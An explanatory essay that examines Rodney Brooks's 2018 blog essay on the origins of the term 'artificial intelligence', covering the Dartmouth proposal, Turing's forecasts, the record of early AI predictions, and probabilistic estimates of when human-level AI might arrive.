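# Rodney Brooks's essay "The Origins of 'Artificial Intelligence'" and his reading of AI history

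## What the essay is and what it argues

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published the essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* on his blog on 26 April 2018. He describes how the field got its name in the 1950s, what its founders hoped to build, and how far the field still was from building it after sixty-two years of research. He concludes that machines with human-level intelligence are not about to arrive. He wrote for people outside the field, especially journalists, who he thought were mistaking a very old research goal for a new one.

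Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a later name for the same thing, which Brooks treats as a label used by a few small groups. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability. Other writers define these terms differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting literature, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing definitions, the strictest of which requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Brooks sets no such test in the April essay. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the first part of a July 2018 sequel, he adds that everyone who talks of AGI or superintelligence expects some sort of sentience, so he might not accept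 a system as AGI just because it had completed a long list of tasks.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, change as the network trains on examples. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In the simple version Brooks describes, each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total *s* into a number between zero and one, commonly with the formula f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training means showing the network examples with known answers, often millions of them, and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Back propagation, a technique from the 1980s, passes the error backwards from the output so that the weights in earlier layers change too.

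### Brooks and mainstream AI

Brooks grew up in Australia, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed the institute's AI laboratory and then its successor, CSAIL, from 1997 to 2007. In 1990 he and two of his students, Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, founded iRobot, which released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. When the April essay appeared, he was chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots and closed that October.

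Brooks began in the tradition he later attacked. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, notes that Brooks's papers of the early 1980s dealt with planning and symbolic reasoning, the mainstream approach in which a program manipulates symbols that stand for things in the world. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) dates his break with this approach to December 1984, when he was staying with his in-laws in Thailand and had little to do but watch insects. The insects hunted, mated and dodged his hand, though their brains, some with perhaps 100,000 neurons, could not be doing the mathematics he was demanding of his robots. Back at MIT he built a robot called Allen that followed three simple rules (avoid obstacles, wander, head for distant places) and had no central plan. Two prominent researchers later told him that when he explained Allen at a conference, one of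 them had whispered to the other to ask why this young man was throwing his career away.

### The series and the 1991 paper

The April essay belongs to Brooks's series on the future of robotics and AI. His index page, *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight posts dated between August 2017 and July 2018. He designed them to stand alone and be read in any order, but his suggested order puts the origins essay first, even though three of the others came out before it. A 2018 notice on the robotics news site Robohub, *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI*, described the series as gathering wide attention. The essay began as a footnote to one of the longer posts and grew too long for it.

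The essay also updates a much more substantial paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), which Brooks wrote on winning the Computers and Thought Award. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gives that award to a young researcher. Ordinary contributors had a limit of six pages, but the limit was relaxed for the award winner, and Brooks submitted twenty-seven pages containing more than 25,000 words.

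The paper is a critical history that argues that the design of computers had shaped what AI researchers took thinking to be. The computers of the day had one fast processor and a large passive memory, and they were hard to connect to cameras or motors. They suited search, in which a program works through a branching tree of possible steps until some branch reaches the goal. Search works well for chess and logic proofs, but not for moving around in a changing physical world. Brooks argued that researchers had first chosen this approach for convenience, and that it came to be treated as a principle once newcomers forgot the reasons for it. He contrasted it with the biology of animals and with the robots from his own laboratory, which had two properties that he thought mainstream AI had dropped. The first was situatedness, meaning that the robot responds to the world here and now rather than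 to an abstract description of it. The second was embodiment, meaning that the robot has a body and feels the effects of its own actions.

He was just as critical of neural networks. He wrote that a single technique had twice set off a bandwagon, first the perceptron training rule of around 1960 and then back propagation, and that both times enthusiasts had forecast the demise of every other form of computation. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to this paper and its companion "Intelligence without Representation", rejected his remedy, arguing that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research and that operating systems or databases offer real-world test beds at much lower cost.

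The 1991 paper ends with the same judgement as the 2018 essay, that the field was a long way from its early ambitions, but Brooks's explanation changed. In 1991 he thought the field had taken a wrong turn and that he knew how to correct it. In 2018 he blames nobody. He says the researchers worked hard and some were brilliant, and he infers from their failure only that the goal is very hard. This explanation is gentler but harder to check, because the main evidence for it is the time that has passed.

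Brooks argues from history again in his November 2026 essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. He uses the two-hundred-year history of steam power to warn that every successful technology eventually meets problems it cannot solve. He also acknowledges that machine learning has had "tremendous success after success".

### The essay part by part

The April essay opens with a phrase from *The Tempest*, "past is prologue", which Brooks says he means in both the senses readers have found in it. One is that the past has fixed the course of what follows, so anyone who wants to know where AI research will go next should study how it got here. The other is that the past was only a preliminary and most of the work lies ahead, or as Brooks puts it, "We have hardly even gotten started on Artificial Intelligence".

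"The Early Days" covers the mathematician Alan Turing's papers and the later Dartmouth proposal, the 1955 funding request in which the field's name first appeared. Brooks works from the original documents, and MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks Bio* pages hold his collection of scans, which includes the proposal and Turing's papers. He takes from these documents how ambitious the field was at the start. He writes that human-level performance was the original inspiration and went on drawing most researchers into the field for sixty years.

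"Towards Today" explains why people with such a large goal spent decades on small problems. In the early 1960s, to give a computer a picture, a researcher had to photograph the scene on film, make a print, attach it to a drum and rotate the drum in front of a single light sensor. Even in the late 1970s, connecting a camera directly to a computer took twenty or thirty pounds of equipment and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Researchers therefore worked on games, symbolic algebra, theorem proving and arithmetic problems in typed English, which needed almost no sensing or action. The blocks world, a simplified setting of toy blocks, then became the main test bed for decades. In 1963 Larry Roberts at MIT had shown that a program could recover the edges of carefully lit wooden blocks, and others took this as justification for skipping perception and giving their programs a ready-made description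 of the blocks.

Brooks had told the Roberts story before, less charitably. In his 1991 paper, he said Roberts's thesis had misled people into believing that finding lines in images was a solved problem, when almost thirty years later no program could get such clean results from a single natural image. In the 2018 essay, he describes the same researchers as sensible people who worked on problems where their tools let them make progress and did not expect one magic breakthrough to finish the job.

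The essay then describes how the field split up. By Brooks's count, at least twenty or thirty groups, each with a shared problem, broke away and founded their own journals and conferences. He belonged to two of them. Artificial Life studies how order arises from disorder, and Simulation of Adaptive Behavior studies how perception, action and computation together produce what animals do. Both were still active in 2018, but neither had met its early goals. As an example, Brooks cites the worm *C. elegans*, which has 959 cells, 302 of them neurons. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram, but still nobody can simulate how those neurons produce much of the worm's behaviour. Computer vision, by contrast, did have real engineering impact, and Brooks uses it to show the scale of a large research effort: thousands of researchers, four or more major conferences a year for over thirty-five years,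 and half a dozen major journals, one of which had published 2,080 articles.

Brooks maintains that all of these people were ultimately after general human intelligence. A passage that Jordanous quotes from the companion paper, "Intelligence without Representation", complicates this claim. In it, Brooks complained that no one talked any longer of replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence" and that the field had retreated into specialised subproblems. The two statements are only just compatible, because general intelligence could remain a distant hope while hardly anyone worked on it directly. The same passage acknowledges that some dreamers still expected the pieces to fit together one day, and Brooks points out that in 1990 he called general-purpose human-level intelligence the "holy grail" of both classical AI and his own research. The 2018 essay does not distinguish between hoping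 for general intelligence and working on it directly.

"Catchy Names" deals with two labels that Brooks thinks have misled outsiders, AGI and deep learning. He spends most of the section reviewing the groups that use the term AGI, and finds that they have built almost nothing. He then explains that "deep" refers to the number of layers in the network, "12 versus 3", and not to depth of understanding. Readers corrected the figure in the comments, since companies routinely used networks of around a hundred layers by 2018, but the correction doesn't affect his point about the word. Brooks says little else in the essay about deep learning, then the most successful technique in the field, and gives no argument here about what such networks can or cannot learn to do.

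In the last part, "Why This Essay?", Brooks estimates that a million person-years of research have gone into AI since 1956. That would average about 16,000 people a year, and he doesn't explain how he reached the million figure. He then says the field is far behind where its founders expected it to be by 2000.

### The argument and its purpose

Brooks argues that human-level AI was the field's goal from the beginning, and that it is still far off even though a very large number of able people have worked towards it for sixty-two years. In his view, the groups that recently renamed the goal have made no engineering progress towards it. He therefore sees no reason to think the field has reached a turning point.

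Brooks is responding to a line of reasoning he attributes to the press and the public. People hear the term AGI, assume that someone has only now started trying to build human-level machines, and expect the new effort to produce astonishing new results. Brooks calls the belief that the effort is new the "bug". This explains why his essay about the future is largely history, and why he writes more about journals and conferences than about algorithms.

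Brooks's stated purpose is modest. He wants to clear up confusions about AI and its researchers' goals, and to let a new generation see "just what a long term project this is". He left his more combative aims for the sequel, which he promised for May 2018 and published in four parts on 15 July. He meant the sequel to stop people worrying about imminent superintelligence, suggest research that could speed AI up, and show how much enjoyable work remained, so that people would take on hard problems instead of flashy demonstrations.

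In the comments under the April essay, Brooks separated the two jobs less clearly. He told a reader who thought concern about advanced AI might be legitimate that the whole point of the posts was to show that predictions that it was close were "way off base". Another reader said they worried about AI too much, and he told them to relax.

In the middle of the essay, Brooks addresses journalists directly. He begs them to do their homework and find out whether a group that describes its work as AGI is making any measurable progress before they write about it. He also tells them not to come back to him in ten years, in 2028, and ask what became of the AGI they were promised.

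## How the field got its name and what its founders hoped for

The Dartmouth proposal and Turing's two earlier papers support Brooks's account of the founders' ambition better than his account of their timetable.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together the scattered people interested in intelligent machines. He and three others asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people the following summer. The others were Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the mathematical theory of information.

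*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is nineteen pages long by Brooks's count, and he presumes that McCarthy wrote the first six. (An editor's note to the 2006 reprint gives the length as eighteen.) Brooks is struck by its lack of ceremony. McCarthy and his colleagues conjecture that any part of learning or intelligence can in theory be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, then go straight on to list some aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem". They don't define intelligence, argue that machines can have it, or remark that the term is new.

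A working definition followed within about a year. After the summer study, McCarthy circulated a list of people interested in the problem, which he defined as getting a machine to behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. Some copies of the proposal have this list attached at the end, so the definition is easily mistaken for part of the original text. The definition supports Brooks's point that human performance was the standard from the start.

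The proposal has seven headings. Brooks picks out five subjects:

- how to program a computer to use human language;
- how to arrange "neuron nets", an early form of neural network, so that they form concepts;
- how a machine could improve itself;
- how it could form abstractions from what its sensors take in;
- whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added.

He skips a heading on the size of calculations. McCarthy and colleagues observed that if a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right, it can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. This is too inefficient to be practical, so they wanted a theory that would measure how much work a calculation needs.

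Under the remaining heading, on computers themselves, the founders claimed that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a general-purpose computer simulate that machine. They conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the computers already available. Brooks quotes this passage at length as a sign of their ambition, since there were only a handful of digital computers in the world and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. The claim, which later researchers disputed, also helps explain why a summer study seemed worth paying for, because if the main obstacle was a shortage of ideas, ten clever people working together might overcome it.

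The individual research plans are more cautious than the introduction. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. He also proposed to develop model brains in simple artificial environments and gradually make both more complex, instead of starting with chess or theorem proving. Minsky described a machine that would learn by trial and error and build an internal model of its surroundings, in which it could test a solution before acting. McCarthy hoped to design an artificial language as concise as English, in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to its own progress on a problem.

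Rochester wrote about originality. An ordinary program follows its rules slavishly, and he wanted one that could form a useful hunch when the rules failed. He thought this could be done either by copying what the brain does or by taking a class of problems that need originality and working out a program for them. He wrote that either approach would probably succeed eventually, but it wasn't clear "how many years or generations it would take".

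The proposal owes its reputation for optimism to a sentence that Brooks does not quote. In it, McCarthy and his colleagues said they thought "a significant advance" could be made on one or more of their problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. That was a bold hope for a field with almost no working programs, but it was a forecast of progress on only parts of the problem. The proposal sets no date for a machine that can do everything a person can, and in the same document Rochester was prepared to wait for generations. It is therefore good evidence of the founders' goals but poor evidence of when they expected to reach them. Brooks's argument depends on dated forecasts, which came later from McCarthy, Minsky and Herbert Simon.

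### What the summer produced

The Rockefeller Foundation was wary of the proposal. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, but Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison told McCarthy that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and called the grant "a modest gamble".

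Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* gives the fullest account of the workshop, based on the participants' own notes. The workshop ran from around 18 June to 17 August 1956. Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher interested in prediction, listed twenty people who attended, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Between three and about eight people came to each daily session. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working together on chess, but no group project came of it. Rochester was willing if nothing better turned up, Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the main problem, and Minsky was "very much against" the idea.

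McCarthy (1987) wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that there was "no real joint work" at the workshop. People already working on AI mostly continued with their previous approaches, and people who worked mainly on other things did not take it up. Only two projects, both begun before the workshop, had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw reported on the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky had theories.

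Some of the summer's discussions led to later work. Minsky suggested that a program looking for proofs in geometry should consult a diagram and try to prove only what was true in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of storing data as lists from Newell and Simon and began developing it into the programming language Lisp in 1958. Ray Solomonoff circulated a paper on how a machine might learn from examples, which grew into a general theory of prediction that gives the most weight to the explanations with the shortest descriptions. His private assessment of the summer was less hopeful, and one of the benefits he listed was "Got idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

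In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said that his hope of substantial progress in one summer had been "very much over optimistic". Brooks could have used this, since it makes the first forecast made under the name "artificial intelligence" also the first to fail. But the forecast was barely tested, because it depended on a selected group working together all summer, and that never happened. McCarthy blamed the shortage of money and the timing of the grant, which came through in December, after most of the people he wanted had made summer plans.

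### How the name caught on

McCarthy explained his choice of name in several ways over the years. He and Shannon had been editing a collection of papers, *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title for it, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, so for the summer study he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", as he put it in *The Dartmouth Conference*.

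McCarthy also wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics, the science of feedback and control in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Grace Solomonoff reports that McCarthy thought cybernetics focused too much on analog feedback, and that he did not want to have to either accept the assertive Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In 2007 he told an interviewer, "I had to call it something". These explanations are reasonably consistent, since the name described the goal plainly without committing anyone to a particular method.

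In an interview with the Computer History Museum, McCarthy said he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before but had never been able to trace it. An etymology entry, *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), cites a use in Edmond Hamilton's novella *Moon of the Forgotten*, published in *Startling Stories* in January 1951, where a giant metal robot has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". Hamilton meant the robot's mental powers, not a field of research, and there is no sign that McCarthy had read the story. The usual statement that McCarthy coined the term is true if it means that he was the first to use it as the name of a science.

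Brooks writes that the phrase "artificial intelligence" seems to have been "easily and quickly adopted". His evidence is a four-page addendum to the Dartmouth proposal, dated 6 March 1956, in which Newell and Simon said they planned to work that summer on chess, theorem proving, and theories of how machines might learn and solve the kinds of problems that people solve. They called their field complex information processing and said that a large part of it "comes under the heading of artificial intelligence". Ray Solomonoff's copy of the proposal also included the addendum, according to the *Directory of Box A*, a list of his Dartmouth papers.

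That is weak evidence, because Newell and Simon were writing for a project that already had the phrase in its title. Four months later, Newell and Simon (1956) returned to their own term in the subtitle of *The Logic Theory Machine*, "A Complex Information Processing System". McCarthy recalled that they kept using it "for some years". Others at the workshop had not settled on a name either. Ray Solomonoff's notes from August 1956 refer to "the art. int. problem" in one line and "T.M.'s", meaning thinking machines, in another. In 1958, British researchers held an important symposium titled *Mechanization of Thought Processes*.

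Brooks is closer to the truth over a slightly longer period. In the spring of 1958 McCarthy and Minsky told the head of an MIT research laboratory that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence project, and he offered them more staff than they had asked for. *artificial intelligence / AI* records that in April of that year a newspaper in Lansing, Michigan, promised readers that their grandchildren would have "artificial intelligence machines" to keep the books, translate languages and drive cars. Minsky was using the abbreviation "A.I." by 1963. So the name did spread quickly, within a few years, but it is harder to say that it spread easily, because the group with the most to show at Dartmouth kept using a different one.

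### Whether the field began at Dartmouth

Strictly speaking, the history of AI begins in 1955, when the name appeared, but *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, describes how much was already under way. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the word "neurons" for the logical building blocks of a computer. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) presented computers as machines that already thought, because they handled information and controlled the sequence of their own operations. Research on neural networks was an established part of cybernetics, and Shannon and McCarthy's collection on automata covered many of the same topics as the Dartmouth proposal.

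McCarthy credited Newell and Simon, who began in 1954, with the first continuous work on AI. Grace Solomonoff quotes a description of the workshop as "a piece of AI mythology", but she believes it had a lasting effect on the field.

This barely affects Brooks's arithmetic. If the work began a few years before 1956, researchers had spent slightly more than sixty-two years on it by the time he wrote. Two other points in the column matter more. The first concerns the ambition that impresses Brooks. If Berkeley was right, thinking machines already existed, and the Dartmouth group stepped back from that claim by counting as thought only activities that computers could not yet do, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. On this view, the goal was bound to keep changing, because a task tended to stop counting as intelligence once ordinary programming could handle it.

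The column also calls AI "a brand", which researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support for it. Brooks takes the founders' language as evidence of what drew people into the field for the next sixty years. Some of them surely wanted to build a human-level mind, and McCarthy thought it important that the name expressed the long-term goal. But a name that helps win grants will also attract people with a narrower problem to solve, and the documents of 1955 and 1956 can't show how many of the thousands who came later had these narrower aims.

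### Turing's forecasts

Turing had set out much of the programme before the field had a name. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he considered a machine that would imitate a whole person. As Brooks describes his reasoning, the brain might be too big to fit inside the moving body and would then have to operate it from a distance. The sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough either, so Turing proposed to begin with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent with translation and mathematics. His superior at the National Physical Laboratory, a grandson of Charles Darwin, disapproved of the report and did not allow him to publish it. It appeared in 1970, long after Turing's death.

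Turing's better-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing offered the game as a more manageable substitute for the question of whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play it well.

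Brooks overstates how well Turing expected the computer to do, which makes Turing look more rash than he was. Brooks reports that Turing gave the computer a 70% chance of fooling a person. Turing actually wrote that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, which means the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time.

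Brooks also thinks Turing believed that a machine able to think as well as a human would be possible by 2000. This goes further than Turing's forecast about the game, which concerned five minutes of typed conversation. Turing also predicted, as Communications of the ACM notes, that "general educated opinion" would accept the idea of thinking machines by the end of the century.

Brooks compares Turing's figure of 3,000 person-years with the million person-years that he thinks all AI research had used by 2018, but the two figures measure different things. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, enough to fill the computer's store by hand. He immediately added that a faster method was desirable, and proposed a simpler program, modelled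 on a child's mind, that people could educate. The 3,000 person-years were therefore his estimate of the work needed to win the imitation game by a method he hoped to avoid.

Language models had passed Turing's mark by 2025, about twenty-five years later than he predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, above even the higher threshold that Brooks mistakenly attributed to Turing. Without the persona, they did so 36% of the time, still above the 30% Turing had predicted. Meta's Llama 3.1, which judges picked as the human 56% of the time with the same persona, has 405 billion parameters.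 Storing them at the usual precision takes several thousand times the memory Turing allowed.

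## Whether past overpromising shows that human-level AI is far off

Most of Brooks's evidence in the April essay is slow progress, much of it from fields he worked in himself. He does not accuse AI researchers of constant hype. He writes that the people who spent decades on simulated toy blocks did not think human-level AI was "just around the corner". He says of the founders only that they thought they were working on key components of general intelligence, and that some believed the goal was "not so very far off".

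Artificial Life had some practical success with genetic algorithms, which look for good solutions by varying candidates and keeping the best. But Brooks reports that its researchers could not explain how living things arise from non-living matter and had no good definition of life. They also hoped to simulate programs that would keep evolving into better ones. Early trials looked promising, but thirty years later nobody had evolved even the rudiments of general intelligence in a very simple creature.

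The worm *C. elegans*, Brooks's example from Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, remains hard to simulate. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay on the site ponder, still calls the problem unsolved. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used the worm's wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small output stage. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better on the test tasks, though the results depended heavily on the set-up.

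In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked very realistically. They call the result biologically meaningless and warn neuroscientists that a model can produce the right behaviour without being right about the animal. The experiment is awkward for Brooks because, if engineers can get convincing behaviour without understanding the biology, slow progress on the worm is weak evidence of how soon they could build an intelligent machine.

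Brooks uses computer vision, his example of a large research effort, to show how long things take. The example is awkward in a different way, because the field had already changed suddenly six years before he wrote the April essay. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he writes that neural networks took over image labelling from the conventional methods in 2012.

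### The forecast record

For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read the original texts of many early predictions. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much past hype should lower its expectations of current forecasts. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He set no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would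 arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples of overpromising are less certain. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made it in 1988.

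The most quotable forecast is probably the least reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could roam the moon for months without instructions. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977.

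A survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence:

| Estimate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The fifty years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right. Most early publications contained no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one.

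He concludes that the early hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. He also thinks that the second wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Expert systems are programs that encode a specialist's rules for a narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and investors hoped for more products like it. The forecast collection he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers were also warning against hype themselves, including at a 1984 panel where the term "AI winter", for a collapse in funding and interest, originated.

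Brooks has caught himself exaggerating in the same way. In a 1988 magazine column, which he reposted with commentary in *AI: great expectations* (2025), he mocked the Stanford professor Bernard Widrow for predicting in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks reread the paper, he found that Widrow had written only of a machine that people would teach in "the language of men". Brooks admitted overstating the claim, though he still thought it wildly premature. Widrow was planning a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, and Brooks reckons that talking to computers in English took more than a billion times as many.

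### From past failure to present doubt

Brooks put his argument most bluntly in the comments under the April essay. Human-level AI, he told a reader, "always seems very close to people just entering the field". It had seemed so for more than sixty years, and each group of newcomers had insisted that now really was the time. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Earlier generations of researchers thought human-level AI was near.
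2. They were wrong.
3. Nothing relevant has changed.
4. So today's optimists are probably wrong too.

The record shows overpromising by only one generation of AI researchers, from roughly 1956 to 1973. Even then opinion was divided, and for some decades afterwards few experts talked of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Brooks's own description of the blocks-world researchers also suggests that overpromising was limited. If so, he has fewer failed forecasts to use as evidence that human-level AI is far off.

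The optimists were wrong about dates, but a missed date shows only that the forecaster was too early, and some were early by decades rather than centuries. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In his 1988 column, Brooks was amused by Edmund Berkeley's 1949 vision of automatic stenographers and translators. In 2025 he acknowledged that both now exist, and that Widrow was "directionally right" too, since language models write programs from instructions in English. He maintains that none of these people had good grounds for their optimism at the time, which is fair.

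The answer then depends on whether anything relevant has changed, and Brooks's own essay contains evidence that it has. To explain the word "deep", he lists what it took to train networks with many layers: far more computing power, a better formula inside each unit, and a way of training the network in stages. Changes like these could make the next decade unlike the previous six.

A sceptic who thinks such changes are not enough needs an argument about methods. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one in 1965, when the field was nine years old and had little history of failure. He attacked the techniques researchers were using. Muehlhauser had expected the critique to be poor, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

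### What sixty-two years of failure are worth

Suppose someone knew only that people had tried to reach human-level AI every year since 1956 and failed. Laplace's rule of succession can convert that record into a probability of success in the next year. It assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials, every value of that chance is equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2).

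When Brooks wrote in 2018, N was 62, so the chance of success the following year was 1/64, or about 1.6%. The chance of ten more failures was 63/64 × 64/65 × … × 72/73, which simplifies to 63/73. The chance of success within ten years was therefore 10/73, or about 14%.

The rule therefore supports Brooks's advice not to expect human-level AI by 2028, with odds of about six to one against it. It gives much less support to the view that human-level AI is centuries away. On the same assumptions, the chance of success reaches one half after another 63 years, in 2081, and the chance that it takes more than two hundred years is only 24%.

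However, the rule gives ambitious research projects a far too high chance of early success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it would have given the Dartmouth group a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. He replaces the 50% with a lower starting figure, based on how long comparable projects have taken. His central choice is 1 in 300 per year.

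With that figure, sixty-two failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/362, and the chance of success within ten years of 2018 comes to 10/371, or 2.7%. This favors Brooks more than Laplace's 14% does, but almost all of the pessimism comes from the low starting estimate, and the failures add very little. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against human-level AI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance much below 5% must have expected, before any research began, that human-level AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

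The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years makes almost no difference by 2018, because it multiplies both the past failures and the future attempts by twelve. Measuring effort instead of time can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains two of Davidson's alternatives, in which a trial is a 1% increase either in the total research done so far or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. If either is growing fast, a decade contains many more trials. Davidson's central estimates for human-level AI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power.

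Brooks estimates that AI research has taken a million person-years, an average of about 16,000 researchers a year. That total is not absurd. If "thousands" of computer vision researchers means 5,000, then thirty-five years of their work makes 175,000 person-years, and Brooks counts at least twenty or thirty other groups, though many were surely smaller. But the field began with about twenty people at Dartmouth, so most of the million person-years must have come late.

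If each person-year counts as one of Laplace's trials, another ten years at 16,000 researchers a year again gives about a 14% chance of success. With 50,000 researchers a year, the chance would be one in three. The 50,000 is only an illustration, and the rule is still too generous to optimists. But the calculation shows that past failures in a large, fast-growing field are less discouraging than Brooks's sixty-two years suggest.

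None of these calculations uses evidence about how close machines are to human-level intelligence. Davidson leaves it out deliberately and regards this as both a feature and a weakness of his method. In the July 2018 sequel, Brooks set out his views on what was missing.

### Chemistry, fusion and gravitational waves

The sequel also contains his longest forecast. At the start of *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks suggests that human-level AI will take "a hundred years, or more, of concerted effort". A few paragraphs later he suspects it will take hundreds. He supports this with a list of things that took a long time:

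- Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in commercial use.
- Controlled nuclear fusion had been "forty years away" for more than sixty years.
- Chemistry took millennia, despite the obvious rewards for anyone who could turn lead into gold.

These examples show that hard problems can remain unsolved through several generations of able people, but not how long AI will take. If AI took as long as detecting gravitational waves, counting from 1956, it would arrive in 2055. Davidson compiled a more encouraging list of eleven ambitious scientific and engineering goals, with a median time to success of seventy-five years, which would point to 2031. His list leans towards projects that succeeded, just as Brooks's leans towards slow ones. Brooks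 gets from decades to centuries by adding that AI is much more complex than any of his examples. That may be true, but it is his judgement about AI and doesn't follow from the comparison.

Brooks has since become more optimistic about one of the examples. In November 2026 he wrote that practical fusion looked more and more likely within ten to twenty years.

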